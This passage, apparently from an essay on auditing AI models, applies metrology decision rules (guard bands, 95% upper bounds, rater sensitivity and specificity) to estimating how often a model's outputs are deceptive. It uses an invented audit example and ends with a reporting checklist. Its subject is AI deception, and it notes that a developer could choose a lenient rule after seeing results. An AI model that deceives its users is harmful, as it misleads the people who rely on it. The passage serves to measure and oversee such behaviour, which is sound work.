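| True rate | Chance of passing with simple acceptance | Chance of passing with the 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | More than 99% | 87% |
| 2% | 95% | 49% |
| 5% | 50% | 7% |
| 8% | 9% | Less than 1% |

The guard band nearly eliminates the risk of passing a model with a rate of 8%, but about half of the models with a harmless rate of 2% would not pass. At a rate of exactly 5%, the risk of passing is 7% instead of the intended 5%, because the calculation underestimates the uncertainty when the estimate happens to be low. A larger audit reduces both risks. If the rater judged 800 outputs and called the same share "present", the upper bound would fall from 4.9% to 4.2%.

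These figures use a normal approximation, which is unreliable this close to zero, so the auditor should check them by simulation. The method used for the uncertainty budget gives upper bounds of about 6.8% with 100 absent items and 4.9% with 1,000, so neither verdict changes.

Another reasonable method does change the second verdict. If the auditor cuts off the normal curve at zero and rescales the rest, the probability that the true rate exceeds 5% rises from 4.3% to 5.1%, so the model just misses the 95% requirement. When the verdict depends on a choice like this, judging more outputs is better than arguing about the method.

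### Who sets the limit and the risks

Statistics can't determine whether 5% is the right limit. JCGM treats choosing both limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of getting it wrong. If people can say how bad each kind of mistake is, they can calculate the guard band. With 1,000 absent items, the estimated probability that the model breaks the limit is 4.3%, so passing it has the lower expected loss as long as a false acceptance is less than about 22 times as bad as a false rejection. With 100 absent items, the probability is 17%, and the ratio falls to about 5.

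A developer loses money when an auditor wrongly rejects its model, while users and others usually suffer much of the harm from a wrong acceptance. A developer that sets its own limit after seeing the result can choose a rule that the model passes, such as 1.645 standard uncertainties instead of two. It would be safer for a regulator or customer to set the limit and the acceptable risks. Otherwise, the developer could publish the limit, the acceptable risks and the method of calculation before the audit starts.

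An auditor also knows less than the factory in JCGM's example. The factory can measure a large sample of resistors to see how many are near the limit, and use that to calculate what share of its decisions will be wrong. Nobody has a comparable set of models with known rates of deception, so an auditor can calculate the risk for an assumed true rate, as in the table, but not how often such audits reach the wrong verdict in practice.

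### When people dispute the concept

A critic may object that this precision gives a verdict false authority. People disagree about what deception is, and an upper bound of 4.9% can make it look as if the auditor has settled the question.

The objection is right that the bound leaves out uncertainty about how to define deception. Adding reference items can't show which definition is correct. Suppose 3% of the model's outputs are bluffs in games that users asked it to play. If bluffs don't count as deception, the estimate is 1.8% and the model passes. If they do count, and the rater's error rates stay the same, the estimate is 4.8% and the upper bound is 8.2%.

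But an informal verdict depends on the same choice of definition, and the choice is harder to see. With an explicit rule, the auditor can calculate the result under each definition and show that the disagreement about bluffs changes the verdict. People can then debate how to treat bluffs instead of whether the auditor was careful.

This reply works only if the rival definitions are clear enough for raters to apply. JCGM restricts its procedures to properties defined in enough detail to have "an essentially unique true value". If nobody can write such a definition, the auditor should describe what the raters found without issuing a pass or a fail. The auditor should do the same if clear definitions give different verdicts and nobody with the authority to choose between them has done so.

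### What to report about the raters

Readers can't judge a verdict without information about the people behind it. Agreement between raters, which studies of feature names often report, isn't a substitute for their error rates. The table lists what an audit report should state, with the invented audit as an example:

| What to state | Invented audit |
|---|---|
| Who judged, and any stake in the result | One trained contractor with no ties to the developer |
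| What counted as "present" | A statement that contradicts what the model has been told, except for bluffs in games the user requested |
| What the rater saw | The whole conversation, without another rater's answer or a model's verdict |
| How the auditor chose the items | 400 outputs drawn at random from one month of use |
| Reference items and the source of their answers | 100 present and 1,000 absent, mixed unmarked into the work; three experts judged each one separately |
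| Error rates, with 95% intervals | Sensitivity 0.88 (0.80–0.93), specificity 0.94 (0.92–0.95) |
| When the auditor measured them | During the same month as the audit |
| Result before and after correction | 7.5% before; 1.8% after, with an upper bound of 4.9% |
| Limit and acceptable risk, and who set them | 5% of outputs and a 5% risk of false acceptance; the customer set both before the audit |
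| Verdict | Pass, by a narrow margin |
| What would have changed the verdict | One more "present" answer; two reference items wrongly labelled "absent" that the rater correctly called "present"; counting bluffs as deception |

For an audit of features, the report should also identify the model and autoencoder versions and state whether raters saw inputs from the whole activation range or only the strongest activations. If the auditor removed features, the report should compare the result with that of removing the same number of randomly chosen features.

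The report should also include the raw counts: 30 "present" answers among the 400 outputs, 88 among the 100 present reference items and 60 among the 1,000 absent ones. Readers can then recalculate the verdict using a different limit or risk of false acceptance.
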